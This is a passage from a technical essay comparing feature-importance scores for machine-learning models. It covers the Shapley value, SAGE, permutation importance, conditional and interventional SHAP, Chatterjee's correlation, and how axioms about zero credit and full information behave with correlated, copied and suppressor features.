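Removing $X_3$ first causes no loss, so one factor becomes infinite for the two orders that begin with $X_3$. In the limit, those two orders get all the weight, and $X_3$ gets a score of zero. Feldman's 2005 method uses the same weights for linear regression, and Herin and colleagues extend it to other models.

Like any average over orders, the method keeps sum-to-total, but it gives up linearity because the weights depend on $v$. It can also give zero to a useful substitute. With $\rho = 0.99$, $X_3$ would get zero even though an analyst could use it in place of $X_1$ and still explain 99% of the variance. If $X_1$ requires an expensive test and $X_3$ a cheap one, the Shapley value is more helpful because it gives $X_3$ a positive score.

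### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues want every importance score to give zero credit to features like $X_3$. Under their *minimal axiom*, a feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is conditionally independent of $Y$ given all the other features.

They illustrate the problem with an experiment on SAGE in which two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target is a multiple of the first. They trained gradient boosting models on 10,000 samples, repeated this 100 times, and found that SAGE gave the second feature a nonzero score. The second feature's exact Shapley value is 18% of the target's variance, the average of the 36% it explains when added first and the 0% it contributes when added last. They argue that such credit causes false discoveries and makes the list of "important" features too long to be useful.

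The claim that SAGE gives zero only to features independent of the target and of all other features is too strong. In the Correlated XOR example, SAGE gives zero to both $X_3$ and $X_5$, although each determines the other.

By their analysis, leave-one-out scores, permutation importance, conditional permutation importance and the squared coefficients of a correctly specified linear model all pass the minimal axiom. The value of a feature alone fails, as does the Shapley value, which standard SAGE estimates. Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature's value with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the other features. For squared error and the best possible model, this increases the error by exactly twice the leave-one-out score, because the predictions from the original and replacement values behave like two independent draws, and the average squared difference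 between two such draws is twice their variance. So a method that only changes the model's inputs can measure the same quantity as one that retrains the model.

These results assume that $Y$ is a function of the features plus independent noise, with a similar condition for yes-or-no targets. Ewald and colleagues show why this assumption is needed with a counterexample in which $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$. Because $X_2$ affects only the spread of $Y$, its leave-one-out score based on squared error is zero, although $X_2$ is not conditionally independent of $Y$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this limit because most prediction models capture only the mean.

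Marginal SAGE, which fills in missing values without regard to the known ones, fails the axiom, although they also say it passes. It gives unused features zero, but it can give zero to useful ones as well. In the wheelchair example, suppose that the patients' weights and the wheelchairs' weights both have variance 1. With no features known, the squared error is 1. If only the wheelchair's weight is known, marginal SAGE subtracts it from the average scale reading, and the error rises to 2. If only the scale reading is known, the error is 1, and adding the wheelchair's weight cuts it to 0. So the wheelchair's weight gets −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second, which average to zero, even though it is not conditionally independent of the target.

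The minimal axiom has a drawback even when a method satisfies it. In the causal chain, $X_1$ affects everything after it but gets zero because the dataset also contains $X_3$. If nobody had recorded $X_2$ and $X_3$, $X_1$ would get all the credit. A doctor who can treat only $X_1$ would learn nothing useful from a score of zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues themselves say that reducing the importance of overlapping features, such as a house's floor area and its number of rooms, suits some goals and not others.

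### The dispute over permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column, which breaks the feature's link to the other features as well as to the target. Ewald and colleagues therefore warn that a feature can get a high score merely because it is associated with other features, and that one can't tell from the score whether the feature adds information beyond them.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree. They think the score should describe the best possible model, not whichever model someone happened to train. Let $m(X)$ be the best prediction under squared error and $X'$ the data after shuffling. With independent noise, the growth in error is

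$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m(X) - m(X'))^2\big] .$$

This is zero only if shuffling never changes the best prediction. The unused $X_3$ therefore gets zero although it is correlated with $Y$, and the wheelchair's weight gets a positive score although it is independent of $Y$. On this view, a permutation importance of zero corresponds to conditional independence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that the conditions under which Ewald and colleagues link a score of zero to independence from $Y$ also imply conditional independence.

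Their argument doesn't cover the earlier example from Ewald and colleagues, in which the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$ for two identical features unrelated to the target. That model makes the best possible prediction on real data, yet $X_1$ gets a positive score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. That assumption is too weak, because if $X_2$ were $X_1$ plus a little bounded noise, shuffling would still create combinations that never occur, and the data wouldn't determine the best prediction for them.

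Trained models have a similar problem with combinations that are merely rare. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge this and know of no fully valid significance test for permutation scores. They argue that a well-trained model learns to ignore irrelevant features, so shuffling them does no harm, and they support this with experiments on many types of model.

Their test on the bike rental data is less convincing. Permutation importance gave the year a score of zero, while SAGE gave it credit. But in the version of the data that Ewald and colleagues describe, the number of days since data collection began already determines the year. The theory excludes this kind of exact dependence, and a model could have relied on the year instead. Their second test is better evidence. They added an artificial irrelevant feature correlated with the real ones and got the same result. Their theorem holds for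 the best model when shuffling stays within the range of real data, but the warning from Ewald and colleagues still applies to any other model.

### Taking the smallest gain

*MinShap*, which scores each feature by its smallest gain, enforces conditional independence in another way. If every noise term in the causal chain has variance 1, the features together explain 3 units of variance:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
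|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |
| Smallest gain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

$X_1$ adds 1 if it is added first and nothing if either of the other features is already present. Only $X_3$ adds something in every order. Scoring each feature by its smallest gain across all orders gives zero to the same features as proportional marginal effects does, but it violates sum-to-total.

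*MinShap* derives null monotonicity, the assumption that a gain of zero stays zero in larger sets, from two conditions: the target doesn't cause any of the features, and no independence arises by coincidence. The XOR coins violate the second condition. The wheelchair example violates the first, because the target, the patient's weight, affects the scale reading. The wheelchair's smallest gain in that example is zero. The first condition will often fail in medicine, where the target is often a disease and the features are its symptoms.

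The derivation contains an error, but the result the method needs still holds. Let $Y$ be $A$ plus noise, and let $C$ be a noisy sum of $A$ and $B$. $B$ alone provides no information about $Y$, but it helps once $C$ is known, because it helps show how much of $C$ came from $A$. A feature's gain can therefore be zero for one set and positive for a larger one, even when both conditions hold. However, $B$ adds nothing to the set of all other features, $A$ and $C$, so its score of zero is correct.

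The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 samples, *MinShap* reports better feature selection than leave-one-out scores and two other methods. Its selections were also more consistent across runs, with an average overlap of 0.98 in one setting, against 0.67 for leave-one-out. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, however, the method gave zero to every feature when the target depended on products or XORs. It did the same when each useful feature had a close proxy, because the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. It also gave zero to all 300 features in the tumor data.

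### Credit for suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues object to the opposite kind of credit, which goes to features that have no link to the target but improve predictions by removing noise from another feature. Such a feature is called a *suppressor variable*, and the wheelchair's weight is one. Suppressors are common in brain imaging. One sensor may pick up a brain signal mixed with noise, while another picks up only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large weight in the model. A reader who takes that weight as evidence that the nearby brain region is involved in a disease will be wrong.

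With both variances equal to 1, as before, the scale reading alone explains half the variance of the patient's weight, the wheelchair's weight alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The common scores are then:

| Score | Scale reading | Wheelchair weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 2/3 | 1/3 |
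| Smallest gain | 1/2 | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |

Four of the seven scores give credit to the wheelchair. Proportional marginal effects, which gave the unused feature nothing, give the suppressor more than the Shapley value does. Marginal SAGE gives zero because, for a linear model and squared error, its scores follow the Hoffman-Pratt rule, which gives zero to any feature uncorrelated with $Y$.

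For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommend reporting each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. The covariances are 1 for the scale and 0 for the wheelchair, whereas the weights are 1 and −1.

This rule is right for someone looking for where the information about a disease comes from, but not for someone deciding which measurements to keep, because without the wheelchair's weight the model explains only half the variance. The rule also gives both XOR coins zero, although together they determine the target. Someone auditing the model would also want to know that an error in the recorded wheelchair weight changes the prediction by the same amount.

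### Conditional and interventional value functions

For single predictions, the same disagreement is about how to fill in missing features. Researchers call SHAP's original value function *conditional* and the version that ignores correlations between features *interventional*.

Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, a correlation of 0.6 between $X_1$ and the unused $X_3$, and the input $(0, 0, 2)$. The output is 0, which is also the average output. Under the conditional version, knowing only that $X_3 = 2$ raises the expected output to 1.2, since $X_1$ is probably high too. Learning that $X_1 = 0$ brings it back to 0. Averaging over all orders of the features gives $X_3$ a score of 0.6 and $X_1$ a score of −0.6. Under the interventional version, all three scores are zero.

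Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued in 2020 that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model, because entering a different value for one input is an intervention that doesn't change the other inputs. On this view, SHAP should have computed what Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, which treats features as independent. In the same year, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi also criticized the conditional version for giving credit to features that the model doesn't use. Hugh Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application. They described the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data".

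Changing a model's input is different from changing what that input measures. In the causal chain, the best model uses only $X_3$, so entering a different number for $X_1$ doesn't change its prediction. But a treatment that changed a patient's actual $X_1$ would also change $X_2$ and $X_3$, and so the prediction. Causal Shapley values, which Raskutti and colleagues discuss, can use interventions in the world and give $X_1$ credit. They require knowledge of the causal structure, which analysts often don't have.

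The interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, so two models can agree on all real data and still get different scores. It can also hide a model's indirect reliance on a feature. If a lender's dataset includes race, and the model ignores that column but relies on postcodes, race gets a score of exactly zero. The conditional version would give race some credit, which could alert an auditor to the link between race and postcode, but would also make the model appear to use race directly. The conditional version is also harder to compute, because the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other.

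### Scores built on logical relevance

Another definition of relevance for single predictions comes from formal logic. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) look for sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any member were dropped. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and they require its score to be nonzero exactly when it is relevant.

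This requirement is the stronger form of the null-independence axiom, applied to an unusual value function. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the values in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature never breaks a guarantee, so $v$ never decreases. A feature is irrelevant exactly when adding it to a set never changes $v$. The Shapley value of this $v$ meets the requirement for the reason given earlier for the BP dependency.

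SHAP doesn't meet this requirement. In the earlier two-coin model, the first coin's gains canceled out, so its SHAP score was zero. But both coins are relevant, because neither coin's value guarantees the output by itself.

Huang and colleagues propose a more detailed score based on ways to change the prediction. They find every smallest set of features that can change it while the rest stay fixed, and count the combinations of new values that do so. Each set's count is then divided equally among its members, and the results are scaled by the number of sets. In their example with three features, changing features 1 and 2 together can alter the prediction in one way, features 1 and 3 in four ways, and features 2 and 3 in two ways. The scores are

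$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{2}\right) = \tfrac{5}{6}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{4}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2}\right) = 1 .$$

An unused feature such as $X_3$ can't alter any prediction, so it always gets zero. A feature that the model uses can also get zero for a particular prediction, if no change to that feature would alter the prediction.

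The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones, and Huang and colleagues assume that the features are independent. A feature can therefore count as relevant because of a patient who couldn't exist. Computing the scores can also be slow, since the number of smallest sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. It took a few thousandths of a second for most of the decision trees they tested. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, it took an average of 493 seconds per prediction, compared with about a thousandth of a second for SHAP.

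## Full credit when the features determine the target

A score of zero describes features that add nothing. The full-information axiom concerns the opposite extreme, where the features together leave nothing about the target unknown. If $Y = g(X_1, \dots, X_n)$ for some function $g$, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in N} s_i = 1 .$$

This is a condition on the features as a group. It doesn't require any single feature to score 1.

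### A condition on the value function

Scores that satisfy sum-to-total add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they satisfy full information if $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(N) = 1$ whenever the features determine $Y$. This holds however the credit is divided. With such a value function, the Shapley value satisfies full information, and so does a rule that gives all the credit to the feature whose name comes first alphabetically. Given sum-to-total, the axiom therefore restricts only the choice of $v$.

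Even that restriction is weak, because a value function that gives 1 to every nonempty set satisfies it, even if the features are pure noise. A total of 1 is informative only if the converse also holds, meaning that $v(S) = 1$ *only* when the features in $S$ determine $Y$.

A recipe from Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, leads to value functions that work in both directions. Choose a measure of uncertainty $U$ that is never negative and is zero only when the outcome is certain. Mazo averages the uncertainty that remains after some inputs are known. Comparing this average with the initial uncertainty gives a value function:

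$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[U(Y \mid X_S)\big]}{U(Y)} .$$

If the features in $S$ determine $Y$, no uncertainty remains, so $v(S) = 1$. Conversely, if $v(S) = 1$, the average remaining uncertainty is zero. Since $U$ is never negative, it must be zero for essentially every combination of feature values, so the features determine $Y$. The formula gives mutual information divided by entropy when $U$ is entropy, and the share of variance explained when $U$ is variance. For discrete numerical targets, both equal 1 exactly when the features determine $Y$.

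The BP dependency measures how far the distribution of $Y$ moves, not how much uncertainty remains, so it needs its own proof. Berkelmans and colleagues prove that for discrete variables it also equals 1 exactly when the features determine $Y$. A short version of the argument looks at one outcome, with probability $p$ before learning the features and $q$ afterwards. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1,

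$$|q - p| \;\le\; q(1-p) + (1-q)p .$$

The right side is the straight line joining the left side's values at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. The left side is V-shaped, so it meets that line only at the ends. The average of $q$ is $p$, so the right side averages $2p(1-p)$. Summing over all outcomes gives $2\big(1 - \sum_y p(y)^2\big)$, the denominator of the BP dependency. The ratio is therefore 1 only if learning the features makes every outcome either certain or impossible.

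The choice of $v$ matters less here than it did for null features. Fissler and Pesenti prove that their loss-based measure equals 1 exactly when the features determine the summary of $Y$ that the user wants to predict. For the mean, the median or any other percentile, that happens only when the features determine $Y$ itself. The probability that an insurance claim exceeds a limit is an exception, because a feature that reveals whether the claim exceeds the limit scores 1 even if the amount remains uncertain.

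Two of the axioms contradict each other when the target is constant. Every feature is independent of the target and should get zero, but the features also determine it, so their scores should add up to 1. Constant targets can be hard to spot. In an example from Mazo, the output is $\sin(x_1) + x_2x_3$, but $x_1$ is always $-\pi$, 0 or $\pi$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always 1 and −1 in some order, so the output is always −1. All three value functions are undefined for constant targets, which avoids the contradiction.

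### Continuous targets

Dividing by entropy fails for continuous targets because their entropy can be zero, as in the earlier uniform example, or negative, as when $Y$ is uniform on an interval shorter than 1. Entropy is therefore not a valid $U$ in the formula above. Mutual information alone does not work either, because it is infinite when the features determine a continuous target. Rahman (2015), in *The f-Sensitivity Index*, notes that mutual information has no upper bound and cannot be scaled to run from 0 to 1.

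Rounding $Y$ makes its entropy finite, but the results depend on how fine the rounding is. Suppose a noisy feature gives about 3 bits of information about $Y$. If the rounded target has 10 bits of entropy, the feature is worth about 0.3. If finer rounding raises the entropy to 20 bits, the feature is worth about 0.15. A feature that determines $Y$ exactly is worth 1 in both cases.

The share of variance has no such problem as long as the variance is finite. The BP dependency is also defined for continuous targets, but it can equal 1 when the features don't determine $Y$. In an example from Berkelmans and colleagues, $Y$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the feature is $Y^2$. Learning the feature leaves two possible values of $Y$, one positive and one negative. Each had probability zero beforehand, so all the probability moves and the dependency is 1. The share of variance is 0, because the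 mean of $Y$ stays at zero.

Berkelmans and colleagues defend the score of 1 by arguing that cutting infinitely many possible values to two is almost as good as cutting them to one. That argument is weaker when many values remain possible. Let $Y$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the feature contain every decimal digit of $Y$ except the first three. $Y$ could then be any of 1,000 evenly spaced values, so the feature gives almost no information about its size. The feature explains only one millionth of the variance, but the BP dependency is still 1. The other measures in the family that Rahman studies also reach their maximum here, if it is finite, because they do so whenever the distribution of $Y$ given the feature lies entirely on a set of values that had probability zero before the feature was known.

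### From Rényi's axioms to max-functionality

The condition is older than feature importance scores. In 1959 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi listed properties that a measure of dependence between two variables should have. It should lie between 0 and 1, equal 0 exactly when the variables are independent, and equal 1 when either is a function of the other. Rényi did not require that it equal 1 only in that case, because this would be "rather restrictive", as Berkelmans and colleagues quote him.

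Rényi's maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables. *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties* (2024) lists it among the measures that reach their maximum when $Y$ is a function of $X$, but it can also reach its maximum when $X$ does not determine $Y$. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are whole numbers from 1 to 4 that are always both odd or both even, and are otherwise unrelated. Replacing each even number with 0 and each odd number with 1 gives a correlation of 1, although knowing either number leaves two possibilities for the other.

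Rényi also wanted the measure to be symmetric, which doesn't suit feature importance. If $X$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and $Y$ records whether $X$ is odd, $X$ determines $Y$ but $Y$ doesn't determine $X$. The BP dependency of $Y$ on $X$ is 1, while the dependency of $X$ on $Y$ is 2/3. The statistician Sourav Chatterjee kept a newer coefficient asymmetric for the same reason. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) quotes his explanation: "we may want to understand if Y is a function of X".

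That coefficient, from *A new coefficient of correlation* (2019), is 0 for independent variables and no others, and it reaches 1 exactly when $X$ determines $Y$. It applies the share of variance to a series of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether $Y$ is at least some threshold $t$:

$$\xi = \frac{\int \mathrm{Var}\big(P(Y \ge t \mid X)\big)\, dF_Y(t)}{\int \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \ge t\}\big)\, dF_Y(t)} ,$$

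where $\mathbf{1}\{Y \ge t\}$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise, and the integrals average over thresholds drawn from the distribution of $Y$. *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* (2023) explains the two extremes. If $X$ determines $Y$, it settles every question, so the numerator equals the denominator. If they are independent, learning $X$ never changes the probability of a yes, and the numerator is zero.

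*Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) contrasts this with the ordinary share of variance, which correctly identifies functional dependence but can be zero for dependent variables. When the feature is $Y^2$, the share of variance is 0, Chatterjee's coefficient is 1/4, and the BP dependency is 1.

Researchers who study engineering and climate simulations call the condition *max-functionality*. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, trace it to Rényi and prefer measures that combine it with "zero-independence", meaning that the measure is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Their own measure uses *optimal transport*, the cheapest way to turn one probability distribution into another when moving probability further costs more. It works as follows:

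1. For each value of the feature, find the cost of turning the overall distribution of $Y$ into the distribution given that value.
2. Average these costs over the values of the feature.
3. Divide by the average cost of moving between two independent draws of $Y$.

If the feature determines $Y$, all the probability has to move to a single point. The average transport cost then equals the average cost of moving between two independent draws of $Y$, so the ratio is 1.

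Chiani and colleagues also describe a version that is faster to compute. It still equals 1 exactly when the feature determines $Y$, but its minimum, $b$, is above zero, even for independent variables. As a value function, it can't satisfy two of the axioms at once. If $v(\varnothing) = b$, the scores for a fully determined target add up to $1 - b$ instead of 1. If $v(\varnothing) = 0$, a pure noise feature gets credit because it adds $b$ whenever it joins first. Replacing $v$ with $(v - b)/(1 - b)$ resolves the conflict. But the faster version can also equal $b$ for a dependent feature, so a zero after this correction doesn't prove independence.

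### A single feature that determines the target

A feature is *fully informative* if it determines the target by itself. Pries and colleagues show that such a feature can score below 1. A dataset can contain two of them, and if each had to score 1, the scores would add up to at least 2, when the total is only 1.

Adding a fully informative feature raises $v$ to 1, so its Shapley value is 1 minus the average of $v$ over the sets of features that come before it. Suppose $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to 7, and the features are $Y$ itself and its three binary digits, which add 4, 2 and 1 to $Y$ when they equal 1.

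| Feature | BP dependency | Mutual information / entropy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Digit worth 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Digit worth 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Digit worth 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The number itself is a perfect predictor but scores at most 0.50, so a low score is not evidence that a feature leaves something unexplained.

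The number still ranks first in every column, and Pries and colleagues prove that no feature can outrank a fully informative one under their score. To see why, let $f$ be a fully informative feature and $i$ any other feature. We pair each order in which $i$ comes before $f$ with the order that swaps the two, and let $S$ be the set of features that come before both.

- In the order where $i$ comes first, $i$ gains at most $1 - v(S)$, and $f$ gains at least 0.
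- In the order where $f$ comes first, $f$ gains exactly $1 - v(S)$, and $i$ gains nothing.

Over each pair of orders, $f$ therefore gains at least as much as $i$. The two can tie only if $i$ also always raises $v$ to 1, including when it joins first, so $v(\{i\}) = 1$. The proof uses only that $v$ never exceeds 1, never falls, and equals 1 once $f$ has joined, so it also works for the other two value functions.

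Pries and colleagues prove that if feature $f$ scores exactly 1, then $v(\{f\}) = 1$ and every other feature is null-independent. The score is an average of gains that each lie between 0 and 1, so a score of 1 means that every gain is 1, including the gain from joining first, which is $v(\{f\})$. The other scores can't be negative, and all the scores sum to at most 1, so the others must be zero. By the stronger form of the null-independence axiom, those features are null-independent.

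The reverse also holds. If $f$ is fully informative and all the other features are null-independent, they get zero and $f$ gets the total of 1. Even one imperfect substitute lowers the score. For example, if the only other feature is worth 0.5 by itself, $f$ gets $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$.

A score slightly below 1 also puts a lower bound on what the feature is worth alone, because the case where it joins first has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. With ten features, a score of 0.99 means the feature alone is worth at least 0.90.

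Pries and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that the feature contains all the information needed to determine $Y$. This is correct for discrete targets but not for continuous ones, where the BP dependency can equal 1 even when the feature doesn't fully determine $Y$. If $Y^2$ is the only feature in the earlier example, it scores 1 but doesn't reveal the sign of $Y$.

### Targets that are only partly determined

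In most real datasets, chance or unrecorded causes also affect the target, so the features don't determine it. The axiom then doesn't apply, and only sum-to-total constrains the scores. An analyst can't tell from a total below 1 whether chance or an unrecorded cause is responsible. If the analyst records only one of the XOR coins, the total is 0, as it would be if the target were pure noise.

The axiom also fixes only the end of the scale. Two features that come close to determining their targets show how differently the value functions behave just below it:

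| Feature | BP dependency | Mutual information / entropy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a coin flip, right 99 times in 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Which tenth of the range $Y$ is in, for 1,000 equally likely values | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the feature leaves 100 possible values. The resulting error is small if a rough number is enough, but anyone who needs the exact number still lacks most of the information. A total of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows which value function produced it. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) raises a related concern, that Chatterjee's coefficient has limited explanatory power, and studies the function inside the coefficient's integral as well as the coefficient itself.

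Whether the features determine the target can also depend on how the analyst groups the target's outcomes. Berkelmans and colleagues consider a target that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a feature that records whether it is odd. The feature's importance is 2/3 for predicting the number itself, 1 for predicting whether it is odd, and 0 for predicting whether it is above 2.

### Small samples, identifiers and fine bins

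In real datasets, useless features can also appear to determine the target. In an example from Pries and colleagues, five features and the target are all independent random digits from 0 to 9. Every feature is null-independent and should get zero. But the features have 100,000 possible combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 rows, about 99% have a combination no other row shares. The features therefore almost determine $Y$ *within the sample*. The scores add up to nearly 1, and each feature gets about 1/5.

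The axioms can't prevent a method from giving credit to features that are useless for predicting new rows. If an analyst treats the sample frequencies as the true probabilities, the features determine the target in nearly every row, and none of them is null-independent. Full information then requires the method to give them almost all of the credit.

More data reduces the false totals, but slowly. With 10 million rows, each combination appears about 100 times, yet using sample frequencies in the formulas still gives a false total of about 0.13 for the BP dependency, compared with about 0.02 for mutual information divided by entropy and 0.01 for the share of variance. The BP dependency does worst because it adds up absolute differences between probabilities. These differences shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows per combination, so cutting the false total to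 a tenth takes 100 times as much data, compared with ten times as much for the other two measures.

One way to detect the problem is to include a feature known to be useless. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (2026), which uses optimal-transport measures, adds a dummy variable unrelated to the output. The dummy's true importance is zero, so any other estimate must come from numerical noise. But a single dummy can understate the error for a whole set of features. In the sample of 1,000 rows, one random digit would have an estimated BP dependency of about 0.13, while the five digits together come out near 1. Shuffling the target column and recalculating the total would expose the larger error.

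Identifier columns cause the same problem at any sample size. A patient number that appears in only one row determines every other entry in that row, so it counts as fully informative, and no feature can outrank it under the BP score. If an analyst adds a row number to a large XOR dataset, the row number scores 2/3 and each coin drops from 1/2 to 1/6, even though the row number can't help predict the next row.

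Pries and colleagues accept that features with more possible values can score higher, because extra values can carry extra information. They prove that replacing a feature $X$ with a function of it, such as a coarser version, never raises its score. The replacement leaves $v(S)$ unchanged for sets without the feature and cannot raise $v(S \cup \{X\})$, so the gain from adding the feature never increases. This is reasonable when the probabilities are known. In a sample, however, splitting a continuous feature's bins into smaller ones never lowers its score, even when the smaller bins capture only noise. Once every row has its own bin, the feature identifies each row, as a row number would.

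Smoothing the data instead of binning it causes a similar problem. In the experiment by Berkelmans and colleagues with a true dependency of about 0.621, too little smoothing overfitted the sample and too much hid the relationship. One setting gave an estimate close to the true value, but they could recognize it only because they already knew that value.

### Determined targets that look independent

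For continuous variables, limited precision can hide a dependence completely, and more data doesn't fully solve this. Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and make $Y$ by swapping the first three decimals of $X$ with the next three, so that 0.123456 becomes 0.456123. Each variable determines the other exactly. But if someone keeps only the first three decimals of each, all million combinations are equally likely, so the recorded values are independent. The BP dependency and the share of variance are both 1 for the exact variables and 0 for the truncated ones.

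Swapping longer blocks of digits brings the pair arbitrarily close to independence. Kimeldorf and Sampson published a general result of this kind in 1978, which Stoimenov recounts in a dissertation. For any two continuous variables, including independent ones, there are pairs that determine each other exactly, have the same individual distributions as the original pair, and come arbitrarily close to its joint distribution.

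The axioms therefore conflict with another reasonable requirement, that similar distributions should get similar scores. Consider a dataset with $X$ as its only feature, and let the swapped blocks grow longer. Full information requires a score of 1 at every stage. In the limit, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and null-independence requires a score of 0. A score that satisfies both axioms must jump from 1 to 0, so it can't be continuous.

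Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, study what this means for statistical tests. They credit the basic observation to a 1992 paper by Mikusiński, Sherwood and Taylor. They prove that independence tests based on Chatterjee's coefficient have only trivial power against certain alternatives for which the true coefficient is 1. In those cases, the test detects a perfect relationship no better than a test that ignores the data.

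The sample version of the coefficient shows how this happens. It sorts the rows by $X$ and compares the ranks $r_i$ of $Y$ in neighboring rows:

$$\xi_n = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |r_{i+1} - r_i|}{n^2 - 1} .$$

If $Y$ is a smooth function of $X$, neighboring rows have similar ranks and $\xi_n$ is close to 1. In the example with three swapped digits, neighboring values of $X$ in a sample of 1,000 rows differ by about 0.001 and the corresponding values of $Y$ are almost unrelated, so the expected coefficient is only about 0.02. With 100,000 rows, it is about 0.94. But for any sample size, swapping long enough blocks of digits would hide the relationship again.

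Comparing neighbors makes a perfect relationship look like noise. Counting combinations caused the opposite error with the five random digits. A method that treats nearby values as similar avoids mistaking noise for a perfect relationship, but it may miss a real one.

Relationships this intricate are probably rare outside deliberately scrambled data. *On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures* (2025) gives conditions under which the coefficient changes continuously, and shows that many standard statistical models meet them, including multivariate normal distributions under some regularity conditions. The jump also can't occur if the features and the target have a fixed, finite set of possible values and the target is not close to constant, because small changes in the probabilities then produce only small changes in all three value functions.

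## Copies and overlapping features

The full-information axiom sets the sum of the scores, but many users also expect any feature that determines the target by itself to score 1. This expectation is incompatible with sum-to-total when a dataset contains two such features, so every method for scoring overlapping features has to give up one or the other.

### Why two perfect features can't both score 1

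In the proof mentioned earlier, Pries and colleagues point out that two scores of 1 add up to 2, but the total is only 1. If the dataset had more features, the sum could be 1 only if some of the others had negative scores.

A similar argument works without perfect features. Suppose identical features must get equal scores and adding a copy must leave the existing scores unchanged. If a feature scores $s > 0$ and we add a copy, the copy also scores $s$, so the sum rises by $s$. But the copy adds no information, so the total stays the same. So a method that gives identical features equal scores must either violate sum-to-total or let a copy change the existing scores.

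### How copies dilute credit

When a feature is copied, the Shapley values still sum to the same total, but the individual scores change. If $k$ identical features each determine $Y$, the first one included adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Averaging over all orders gives each feature a score of $1/k$, so the score falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 as copies are added. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that with many copies every score is close to zero, and a reader may conclude that none of the features matters.

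Pries and colleagues prove that adding a copy never raises the original's score. Once the copy has joined, the original adds nothing, so only the orders in which the original comes first still count. If the dataset had $n$ features before copying, the gain from joining a set $S$ keeps this fraction of its old weight:

$$\frac{n - |S|}{n + 1} .$$

A feature's gain from joining first keeps $n/(n+1)$ of its weight, while its gain from joining last keeps only $1/(n+1)$. Copying a feature therefore lowers its score most if it is useful mainly in combination with others.

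In the XOR example, let the dataset record coin 1 twice. A set is now worth 1 if it contains coin 2 and at least one copy of coin 1, the same pattern as the beetle's temperature and two mutations. The scores therefore change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Coin 2 gains 1 unless it joins first, which becomes less likely with each further copy:

| Copies of coin 1 | Each copy | All copies together | Coin 2 |
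|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 1/11 | 10/11 |

The copies split only part of coin 1's old credit, and the rest goes to coin 2. Copying can have the opposite effect when features are substitutes. If two instruments each determine $Y$ and the dataset records the first one twice, the first instrument's combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

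### Is shared knowledge worth less?

Pries and colleagues defend dilution by arguing that information becomes less valuable as it becomes common knowledge. If three columns all reveal the target, an analyst can drop any one of them without losing information. Dilution also stops a hospital from tripling the apparent importance of temperature by storing it in three columns.

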